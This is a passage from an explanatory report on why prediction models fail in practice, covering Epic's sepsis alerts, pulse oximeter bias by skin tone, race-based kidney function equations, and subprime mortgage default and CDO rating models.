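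The rates differed so much that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia, without any information about the patients' lungs. A neural network could easily have used this shortcut, because a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images.

The pneumonia detector trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. To check whether the shortcut was responsible, the researchers selected training images so that the two hospitals had either equal pneumonia rates or rates that differed tenfold. The tenfold difference improved performance on new images from the training hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

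Held-out images from the same two hospitals could not have revealed this fault, because the shortcut works on them too. A calibration plot of the pooled images could also have looked sound. The fault appears when researchers test the model at a new hospital or within a single hospital, where an image's origin no longer predicts the diagnosis.

### What local records could reveal

The first Epic model gave a single score without an interval. An ensemble trained on Epic's data would have done little to reveal errors caused by the billing codes or the doctors' orders, since every member would have learned from both. It might have given some warning about patients who were rare in the training data, such as people with cancer if the original three health systems treated few of them.

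A calibration plot drawn from local clinical data, by contrast, would have revealed the problem. The Michigan researchers drew one in 2021 and found that the model was poorly calibrated. Any hospital with enough patients could have made this ordinary check before switching on the alerts, but hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them first. Correcting the calibration would not have been enough, because rescaling the scores to match the local frequency of sepsis leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.63.

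How much a local test reveals depends on which outcome the hospital uses and which scores it counts.

| Cause of the poor performance | Local test with billing codes | Calibration plot against those codes | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients or practices | Shows a lower AUROC | Often shows a gap | Its own records |
| Scores that rise after doctors' orders | Looks better than it should if late scores count | Can look sound, because these patients do have more sepsis | The time of each order |
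| Sepsis cases billed wrongly | Repeats the error | Can look sound | A clinical definition of sepsis |
| Sepsis that doctors never recognised | Counts these patients as healthy | Can look sound | Expert review of randomly chosen patients |

Only the last two causes require a new definition of the outcome. A hospital can find leakage with its existing definition by excluding the scores that came after an order, as Kamran's team did.

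### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic now advises hospitals to train the model on their own records before use. The model's label for sepsis is based on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function. In practice, researchers infer a suspected infection from orders for a culture and antibiotics.

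*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally trained copies of Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new model did better at every site.

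The old model scored higher in this study than in the 2021 study partly because the two studies included different patients. The 2021 study covered admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included emergency visits, many by people at little risk, who are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. In a separate test of the new model at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

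The alerts are still often wrong. When Wong's team set each site's threshold so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although both had trained the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases.

The published accuracy also leaves out some early cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores for patients who don't yet have a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

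Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem than before. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by at most 0.03. For Sepsis-3, Dutta's team found no fall when they counted scores only up to the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate test. A measure of precision rose with the lactate cutoff, which suggests that the cutoff also changed the mix of patients. This makes the lower AUROC hard to interpret.

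Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the AUROC depends on the definition of sepsis. They tested one set of scores from 198,494 encounters against three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under a definition based on federal quality reporting (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). A vendor and a hospital could therefore report AUROCs 0.09 apart for the same model and patients without either making a mistake.

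Calibration was best for Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, but predicted and observed risk still differed by an average of 5 percentage points, a large gap for a condition that affected only 2.9% of encounters. According to the study, however, the scores are not meant as probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

Epic responded to the 2026 meta-analysis by saying that most of the research concerned its first-generation models, TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports. The point is fair, since the average of 0.65 applies only to the old sepsis model. But in August 2025, according to Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations still used that model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version.

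### One result per patient or one per prediction

A sepsis model produces dozens of scores during a hospital stay, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Most published figures, including all the AUROCs for Epic's models given so far, use one result per patient, usually the highest score before sepsis or discharge. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with judging each prediction separately. In 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area, the new model, without local training, had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

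The two methods can give very different results for the same patient. Suppose a hypothetical patient develops sepsis on her third day in hospital. Her score crosses the alert threshold nine times in the first two days and once in the last eight hours before onset. The per-patient method covers only those eight hours, so it counts a success. The per-prediction method counts one correct alert and nine false ones, which is closer to what her nurses experienced. At Tufts, there were about six false alerts for every correct one by the per-patient method and 24 by the per-prediction method.

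Length of stay also affects the per-patient result. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, so most had little time to reach a high score, which made the model look better. It may have had the opposite effect in Kamran's study of admitted patients. Patients with sepsis in that study met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and had far longer to reach a high score by chance. The old model's 0.62 may therefore somewhat understate how well it performed.

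Other researchers found a smaller drop. Wong's team measured a per-prediction AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next four hours, and Dutta's measured 0.84 for the next eight. Local training could explain part of the difference from Tufts, and the averaging method may matter too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and then averaged the results. If the other teams pooled all hours, higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common, also raised their AUROCs, even though doctors already know which patients have just arrived.

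Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first one, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been useful. A hospital therefore needs to test the alarm with the settings it will use.

### Patients whom Sepsis-3 misses

Sepsis-3 is a better label than billing codes, but it still depends on what doctors do. A patient who never receives a culture and antibiotics cannot count as a case, however ill they are. Live alerts may also prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model appear more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect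 from the alerts less likely.

The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In Wong's study, the median warning before onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across sites. Some alerts that count as early under the formal definition may therefore come after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment. Eight cases are too few to show how often this happens.

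A hospital can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring what happens to patients when doctors see the alerts. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, did this in its emergency department before the new version existed. It compared flagged patients whose care team could see the warning with flagged patients who received usual care. The first group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital, an outcome that does not depend on how sepsis is defined. An alarm that ranks patients poorly may still be useful if staff respond to it well.

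## Pulse oximeters, kidney equations and errors in the inputs

Sepsis alarms and most other hospital scores use vital signs and laboratory results, some of which are consistently wrong before any model runs. A pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through a fingertip, tends to read too high for people with darker skin. For about two decades, American laboratories multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by a fixed factor, which made their kidneys look healthier. Researchers measured both errors by comparing the routine estimate with a more accurate measurement from the same patient.

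### How an oximeter estimates oxygen from light

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs red and infrared light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. An oximeter shines both through the finger, at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometres. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so part of the signal pulses. For each wavelength the device divides the pulsing part (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then takes the ratio of the two results:

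R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

The device converts R into an oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. It uses a curve that the manufacturer fitted to blood samples from healthy volunteers breathing low-oxygen air. A common textbook approximation is

SpO₂ ≈ 110 − 25R

where SpO₂ is the oximeter's reading. The true saturation of arterial blood is called SaO₂.

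Scimex's *At-home blood oxygen monitoring devices less accurate on people with darker skin* attributes the bias to pigment absorbing more light, but this can't be the whole explanation. Skin does not pulse, so dividing the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part should cancel its effect, though in practice the cancellation is imperfect. Pigment absorbs red light more strongly than infrared, and the red source emits a band of wavelengths, so pigment can change the mix of wavelengths that reaches the blood. If R is 0.06 too low, the reading rises by 1.5 percentage points. A calibration curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers would include the effect of their average skin.

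### Readings paired with arterial blood

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. Their first group was 1,333 White and 276 Black inpatients receiving oxygen at the university's hospital, with 10,789 pairs of measurements. The second was 7,342 White and 1,050 Black intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals, with 37,308 pairs.

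The researchers looked at readings between 92% and 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. In Michigan this happened in 11.7% of measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In the larger group the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and state of circulation hardly changed them.

The design had weaknesses. The results describe only patients ill enough for their doctors to order a blood sample. Oxygen levels can change in ten minutes, and race is a crude substitute for skin tone.

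*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided the last two problems. The study tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to Covid patients at home. Staff in 24 intensive care units recorded the oximeter readings immediately before drawing blood, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer. This produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings from 903 patients. At the same true saturation, oximeter readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the device.

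### How a small shift hides low oxygen

The NHS scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the estimated chance of a reading above 94% ranged across the five devices from 1.2% to 26.9% for a patient with light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for a patient with dark skin.

A calculation shows how a shift of a point or so can do this. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. With no bias, about 7% of readings exceed 94%. If readings are biased upward by 1.5 points, about 23% do. The same shift reduces false alarms, and Martin and colleagues also found that patients with light skin were more likely to get a warning they did not need.

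Other evidence looks contradictory. The American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. The college's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that oximeters in the study often read too low and that the error was smaller on darker skin. KFF Health News' *Results From Study On Pulse Oximeters And Skin Tone Add To Confusion* (2026) reports that a study commissioned by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contradicted earlier research.

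The English results suggest how some of this conflict could arise. All five devices read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. An upward shift in readings on dark skin therefore makes them more accurate for patients with plenty of oxygen and less accurate for patients who lack it. Most patients have plenty, so average accuracy can be as good or better on dark skin even when the oximeters miss more of the dangerous cases.

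How much harm this has caused is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that low oxygen missed by pulse oximeters is probably more common in Black patients. Patients whose low oxygen was missed fared worse in most studies, but the reviewers found too little evidence for firm conclusions about whether the consequences differ by race.

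### From the reading to the score

British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to spot patients who are deteriorating. It gives three points for an oxygen saturation of 91% or lower, and two points for 92% or 93%. Three points on a single measurement are enough to prompt an urgent review. If a patient's saturation is 91% but the oximeter shows 93%, the patient gets two points, and the reading alone does not prompt that review. Averaging ten readings would not help, because the oximeter would read too high each time.

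*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found that Black patients' readings were more biased and varied more when repeated. An interval based on that variation would have been wider for Black patients and might have made a doctor more careful, but it would not have shown whether the readings were too high or too low.

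An interval for a single reading would have helped more. According to a sample label in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a reading of 90% may mean a true saturation from 87% to 93%. That range is wide enough to cover a shift of 1.5 points, but it is symmetric, so it doesn't show that a dark-skinned patient with that reading is more likely than a light-skinned one to have a true saturation below 90%.

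Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing towards a diagnosis of sleep apnoea only if oxygen falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer of the airflow-defined breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. The result makes more sense if the oximeter's overestimate grows as oxygen drops, as laboratory studies have found for some devices. A constant overestimate would not have this effect, because it would leave the size of each fall unchanged.

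Unlike label bias, errors in inputs can be revealed by correct outcomes. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict death from oximeter readings without telling it patients' skin tone. The model learns the average risk at each reading. Dark-skinned patients have less oxygen than others with the same reading, so more of them die than the model predicts, and fewer of the others do. A calibration plot of all patients looks sound because the two errors cancel. Separate plots by skin tone would show the errors, but not that the oximeter caused them.

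An ensemble would not reveal the problem, because every member receives the same reading. Even the separate plots would not reveal it if the recorded label also depended on the oximeter. For example, if a hospital counts a low reading as evidence of organ failure, a patient whose oximeter reads too high can look healthy in both the inputs and the outcomes.

### The race coefficient in kidney equations

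Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly takes hours, because staff have to inject a tracer and track how fast the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

In the 1999 study behind the first widely used equation, Black participants had higher creatinine than others with the same measured GFR. The developers therefore added a multiplier for Black patients. They suggested that Black people had more muscle on average, but the evidence for this was thin. A research group called CKD-EPI kept a multiplier in its 2009 equation:

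eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size, and Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. The constant κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women.

Take a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.7. Dividing by 0.9 gives 4.11, so the first bracket equals 1 and the estimate is

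141 × 4.11^−1.209 × 0.993^50 ≈ 18.0

If the laboratory lists him as Black, it multiplies this by 1.159 and reports 20.8. American patients can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. The multiplier therefore keeps him from qualifying, although a White man with the same blood results would qualify. If his eGFR falls by about three points a year, he starts building up waiting time about a year later than he would without the multiplier.

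The group's 2021 equation leaves out race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

with α now −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. It gives this man 19.1 whatever his race, so he qualifies.

An uncertainty estimate would have helped him, because these equations are imprecise. At least 85% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured value. By that standard, an estimate of 20.8 could mean a true rate between about 16 and 30, so a careful doctor might have ordered a direct measurement. But the range would not have shown that the multiplier tended to push Black patients' estimates too high.

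### What changed when race came out

CKD-EPI tested the alternatives on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly. A positive number below means the typical estimate was too high.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |

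The first row supports the critics of the multiplier. The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which could delay their referral to a specialist and their place on the transplant list. In 2020, researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston recalculated the estimates for 2,225 Black patients with kidney disease without the multiplier, and found that a third would move to a more severe stage.

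The second row supports those who warned against simply deleting it. An estimate that is 7 points too low can lead doctors to reduce or withhold drugs that the kidneys clear, and to turn away healthy people who want to donate a kidney. The 2021 equation halves that error but overestimates kidney function for everyone else, so some of them will now see a specialist later. The gap between the two groups' errors also grew, from 3.2 points under the old equation to 7.5 under the new one.

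Whether the change was an improvement therefore depends on which mistakes do more harm, and on whether a laboratory should use race at all. The multiplier made the same adjustment for every Black patient, whatever their muscle mass. Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, eases the dispute because its level depends less on muscle. A race-free equation that combined it with creatinine was more accurate, with a smaller gap between the groups. The American kidney societies recommended the 2021 equation that year, along with wider use of cystatin C.

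The network that runs organ transplantation in the United States banned race-based estimates of kidney function from its waiting-time rules in July 2022. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on the list whom the multiplier had delayed and apply to restore their lost waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time credit, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which managed the list. The change could not help people who had died or whom no doctor had ever referred. It also moved other patients down the list for a scarce supply of kidneys.

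### Why the comparison came so late

Auditors can check any routine measurement the same way. They take a sample of people, including some with normal readings, measure each person with both the routine and the reference method at nearly the same time, and compare the errors between groups. This need not be expensive, because 100 people per group can be enough. If oximeter errors have a standard deviation of 3 points in each group, the standard error of the difference in bias is 3 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.42 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.5 points.

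For oximeters, the better measurement was already in the records of any hospital that drew arterial blood. The first reports of trouble on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. One reason for the delay is how regulators defined accuracy. The standard measure is the root mean square error, which mixes bias with scatter:

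A_RMS = √(bias² + scatter²)

Suppose a device's readings have a scatter of 2.5 points, with no bias on 85% of test volunteers but a bias of 3 points too high on the other 15%, who have dark skin. Its A_RMS is √(2.5² + 0.15 × 3²) ≈ 2.8, which is within the limit of 3 that the FDA recommended in 2013. Martin and colleagues point out that the current international standard requires readings from only ten people and sets no rule on skin tone.

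The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended including volunteers with dark skin, but manufacturers could ignore it. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

For the kidney equations, by contrast, developers had made the paired comparison from the start and derived the multiplier from it. The comparison measured the average difference between two groups of volunteers, but it did not show what caused the difference or whether it held for a particular patient. The later argument was mostly about what to do with that difference.

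### Oximeter rules in 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers provide much stronger evidence. Under the draft, studies should include at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 paired measurements, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three skin-tone groups. For saturations above 85%, the difference in bias between groups should be below 1.5 points.

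Martin and colleagues think this limit may be too generous, because 1.5 points is at the upper end of the differences they found, and those were enough to cause many missed cases. Yet few existing devices may meet the new rules. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* tested 34 oximeters in groups of 24 volunteers. Twenty-eight of the devices passed the 2017 international standard, but only one passed the criteria the researchers expected from the FDA. More devices passed with larger groups, so the small samples probably explain some of the failures. Eighteen devices could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included, which is a good argument for the larger trials.

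The guidance is still a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the final version is on the agency's second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA will publish documents on that list only if resources permit. Until the guidance is final, the 2013 recommendations stay in place. Even the final version will not bind manufacturers, but the agency also wants companies to test oximeters already on the market and plans to list online those that perform equally well across skin tones, according to Healthcare Dive.

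## Mortgage default models, bond ratings and consumer credit scores

Lenders can record defaults more reliably than hospitals can record illness or courts can record crime, because lenders know which borrowers have stopped paying. American mortgage models still went wrong in the 2000s despite these good records. A model fitted to subprime mortgages (loans to people with recent credit problems) from the late 1990s would have underestimated defaults on loans made in every year from 2001 to 2006, apparently because lenders had begun to choose borrowers less carefully. Rating agencies used similar models to rate bonds backed by the mortgages. The safety of those bonds also depended on how many borrowers would default at the same time, and the available records contained little information about that. By contrast, the main fault of consumer credit scores for minority and low-income applicants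 is imprecision, which an uncertainty estimate can show.

### Why similar borrowers became riskier

In securitisation, a lender sells its loans into a pool, and investors buy bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) report in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that the securitised share of new subprime mortgages rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. They argue that this growth changed what information lenders collected about borrowers.

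Investors could see "hard" information, such as a borrower's FICO credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A loan officer could also collect "soft" information that an investor could not verify, such as whether the applicant was likely to lose her job or whether the appraiser had inflated the value of the house. Collecting soft information takes time, which is worthwhile for a lender that keeps the loan and bears the losses, but not for one that sells the loan at a price based only on hard information.

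Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, but 80 of them have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 50% chance. One lender keeps the loans it makes. It interviews everyone and turns away 15 of the 20 risky applicants, so it makes 85 loans and expects 6.5 defaults, a rate of 7.6%. Another lender sells its loans and skips the interviews. It makes all 100 loans and expects 14 defaults. A model trained on the first lender's records predicts a 7.6% default rate for the second lender's borrowers too, because their recorded inputs are identical.

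The early records therefore had selective labels, as bail records do. This did no harm while loan officers kept rejecting the same kinds of people. The general problem is that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned of it in 1976.

Soft information leaves no record, so Rajan and his co-authors looked for its effects on interest rates. For each year, they measured how much of the variation in rates was explained by the credit score and loan-to-value ratio (the R²). That share rose from 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006. Rates for people with the same credit score also became more alike. Their standard deviation shrank by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores from 500 to 599, where soft information should matter most, and by about 0.05 points a year for higher scores.

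Both results fit the theory, but neither directly shows that loan officers stopped asking questions. Credit scores might have become more accurate, for example, which would also have led lenders to rely on them more. The researchers reply that more accurate scores would not have made predictions of default worse.

The published version of the study, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), is less charitable to the lenders. It says they had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the variables investors could see, even if other facts suggested that the borrower was a poor risk. It also reports that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased.

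### A default model tested on later loans

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime mortgages. The model predicted whether a borrower would default within two years, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. Its design resembled that of LEVELS, the model used by the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P). The researchers then applied their model, without refitting it, to loans from the next six years.

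| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Actual defaults were lower for 2003 loans than for 2001 loans, so a lender watching only the default rate would have seen an improvement. But the model's error grew because it predicted a larger fall, partly due to a rising average credit score.

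The errors were largest where soft information should have been most valuable. Among the 2006 loans, a credit score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher with an error about 2 percentage points larger. When the researchers fitted separate models by documentation level and updated them each year, the errors for 2006 loans were 9.8 percentage points for borrowers with full documentation and 20.1 for those with partial documentation. This comparison supports the theory only for later loans. In 2001 and 2002 the errors for the two groups were almost the same, although lenders were already selling many more loans than before.

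The study included a placebo test, which repeated the analysis where the theory predicts no failure, to check that the method did not produce such errors by itself. A model fitted to partly documented loans from 1997 and 1998 underpredicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 by 0.91 points. With 1999 added to the training data, the error for loans from 2000 was 0.97 points. Neither error varied with credit scores or loan-to-value ratios. The paper reports both averages as statistically indistinguishable from zero. That may be slightly generous, since the margin of error for samples of this size would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points if loans defaulted independently. Both errors were still much smaller than the 3.4 points for partly documented loans from 2001.

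Rajan and colleagues also considered two other explanations. Securitisation might have lowered lenders' funding costs, allowing them to accept riskier borrowers. But lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, and rates at a given credit score would have spread out, whereas they actually converged. Borrowers might also have manipulated their credit scores before applying. Their scores should then have dropped soon after they got the loan, especially among people with low scores, but other data showed that such drops were more common among people with high scores.

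An uncertainty estimate from the original model would have been badly misleading. If borrowers defaulted independently, the 95% margin around the predicted default rate of 7.7% for the 608,559 loans from 2006 would have been less than 0.1 percentage points. An ensemble trained on the 1997–2000 loans, or a calibration plot of held-out loans from those years, would not have revealed the error either. Unlike label bias, this fault would appear in a calibration plot of newer loans, once borrowers had had time to default.

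### How much falling house prices explain

Falling house prices do not fully explain why the model underpredicted defaults. A borrower in difficulty can sell the home or refinance when prices rise, but may owe more than the home is worth when they fall. However, the model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2004 and earlier, which had passed the two-year mark before August 2007, when national prices first showed a fall over two years.

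For later loans, the researchers added the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. They also refitted the model each year on all earlier loans.

| | Loans from 2005 | Loans from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the original model | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| After refitting on newer loans | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| After also adding future house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

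According to the study, about half of the error remained after controlling for house prices. On these figures, the share was 59% for 2005 and 40% for 2006. House prices therefore account for a large part of the worst errors, but they cannot explain why the model was already wrong about loans from 2001.

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, give house prices a much larger role. They separate the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

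df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. Investors could have misjudged df/dp, the effect of prices on foreclosures, or dp/dt, the path of prices. Using only data available through 2004, the researchers built default models of the kind that analysts used at the time. Given the prices that followed, the models would have forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007. The main mistake, on this account, was about prices.

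In an August 2005 report, a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of new subprime loans would lose 17% in a "meltdown" in which house prices fell 5% over the life of the deal. When Gerardi and his co-authors were writing, market prices implied a loss of 18.3%. But the bank had given the meltdown a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for a 5% rise in house prices and 15% for an 11% rise.

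In that case, the bank's uncertainty estimate did include the disaster as an unlikely scenario, but a 90% interval, which leaves out the most extreme 5% at each end, could have excluded it. Analysts also couldn't have checked the 5% against the loan records, because nearly all subprime loans dated from years when national house prices were rising.

The way outcomes were recorded also hid some of the danger. If a homeowner refinances twice and then defaults on the third mortgage, data on individual loans show two repaid loans and one default, while data that follow the homeowner for as long as they own the home show one foreclosure. Gerardi and colleagues had both kinds of data, with ownership records that covered Massachusetts from the late 1980s and included a period of falling prices. Models based on the ownership records predicted a larger rise in foreclosures than models based on loans,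 but the industry does not seem to have used them widely.

The two research teams disagree about whether securitisation made lenders careless. Gerardi and colleagues find the argument intuitively persuasive but inconsistent with their results, because most of the uncertainty about losses came from house prices. They acknowledge that their own models often predicted too few defaults. Lenders' standards might have slipped in ways the data did not record, or the models might have underestimated how steeply defaults rise as house prices fall. No research at the time had separated these explanations, and the second could also explain part of the error that remained after the other team controlled for house prices. The errors on loans from 2001 to 2004 are the best evidence that something besides house prices had changed.

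### Default correlation and the rating of bonds

Falling house prices are especially dangerous for bonds backed by mortgages because they affect many borrowers at once. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, which are ranked by priority of repayment. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything. The senior tranche can therefore be much safer than the average asset in the pool, as long as the assets do not all fail together.

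Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain this with two bonds that each have a probability p of default. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds do, which happens with probability

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the defaults. If p is 10%, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time when the defaults are unrelated and 10% of the time when they always occur together. The junior tranche fails if either bond does, so its risk falls from 19% to 10%. Correlation moves risk from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the total.

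With more loans, even a small correlation can matter a lot. Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages of equal size, each with a 10% chance of default, and a default wipes out the loan. The senior tranche loses money if more than 20 borrowers default. In the first column below, the borrowers default independently. In the second, a housing slump has a 10% chance of occurring, and each borrower's risk is 28% in a slump and 8% otherwise, which still averages 10%.

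| Invented pool of 100 mortgages | Independent defaults | Possible housing slump |
|---|---|---|
| Each loan's chance of default | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of defaults | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two loans' defaults | 0 | 0.04 |
| Chance that the senior tranche loses money | 0.08% | 9.6% |

A correlation of only 0.04 makes the senior tranche more than 100 times as likely to lose money. The individual loans are no riskier, so even a perfect credit score for each borrower would not show the difference.

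A model fitted only to records from years without a slump would treat borrowers as independent, with an 8% default rate, and estimate that the senior tranche is almost perfectly safe. Using an ensemble or adding a million more mortgages from the same years would not correct this error, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many slumps the data cover.

Rating agencies modeled defaults as correlated. Their software assigned each asset a random number, correlated with those of other assets, and counted the asset as defaulting if its number fell below a threshold. After many simulated runs, the agency compared each tranche's failure rate with the historical record of corporate bonds. This benchmark left little room for error. In the table that the rating agency Fitch used for CDOs, AAA bonds had a 0.19% chance of default over ten years. Annual default rates across all ten investment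 grades ranged only from 0.02% to 0.75%.

Coval and colleagues simulated what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. They built 40 CDOs, each from 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default over five years and a default correlation of 0.20. The senior tranche made up 88% of each CDO and had a AAA rating. Doubling the bonds' default risk to 10% lowered that rating to the A range but reduced the tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01%.

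Banks often pooled the riskier middle tranches of many deals and divided the new pool in the same way, which produced a "CDO-squared". According to the FCIC, the official commission that investigated the crisis, CDOs created a new source of demand for the lower-rated tranches of mortgage bonds, which could otherwise be hard to sell. In the simulation, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared also began with a AAA rating. When the default risk rose from 5% to 7.5%, the rating dropped to the BBB range. At 10%, the tranche's expected payoff fell by half. Raising the correlation within each original pool from 0.20 to 0.60 reduced its expected payoff by about a quarter.

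The simulation assumed that bonds in different pools were unrelated, which understated the risk. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that mortgages from 2005 and 2006 made up about 75% of the CDOs built from asset-backed securities. Those loans were made under the same relaxed lending standards and were exposed to the same fall in house prices.

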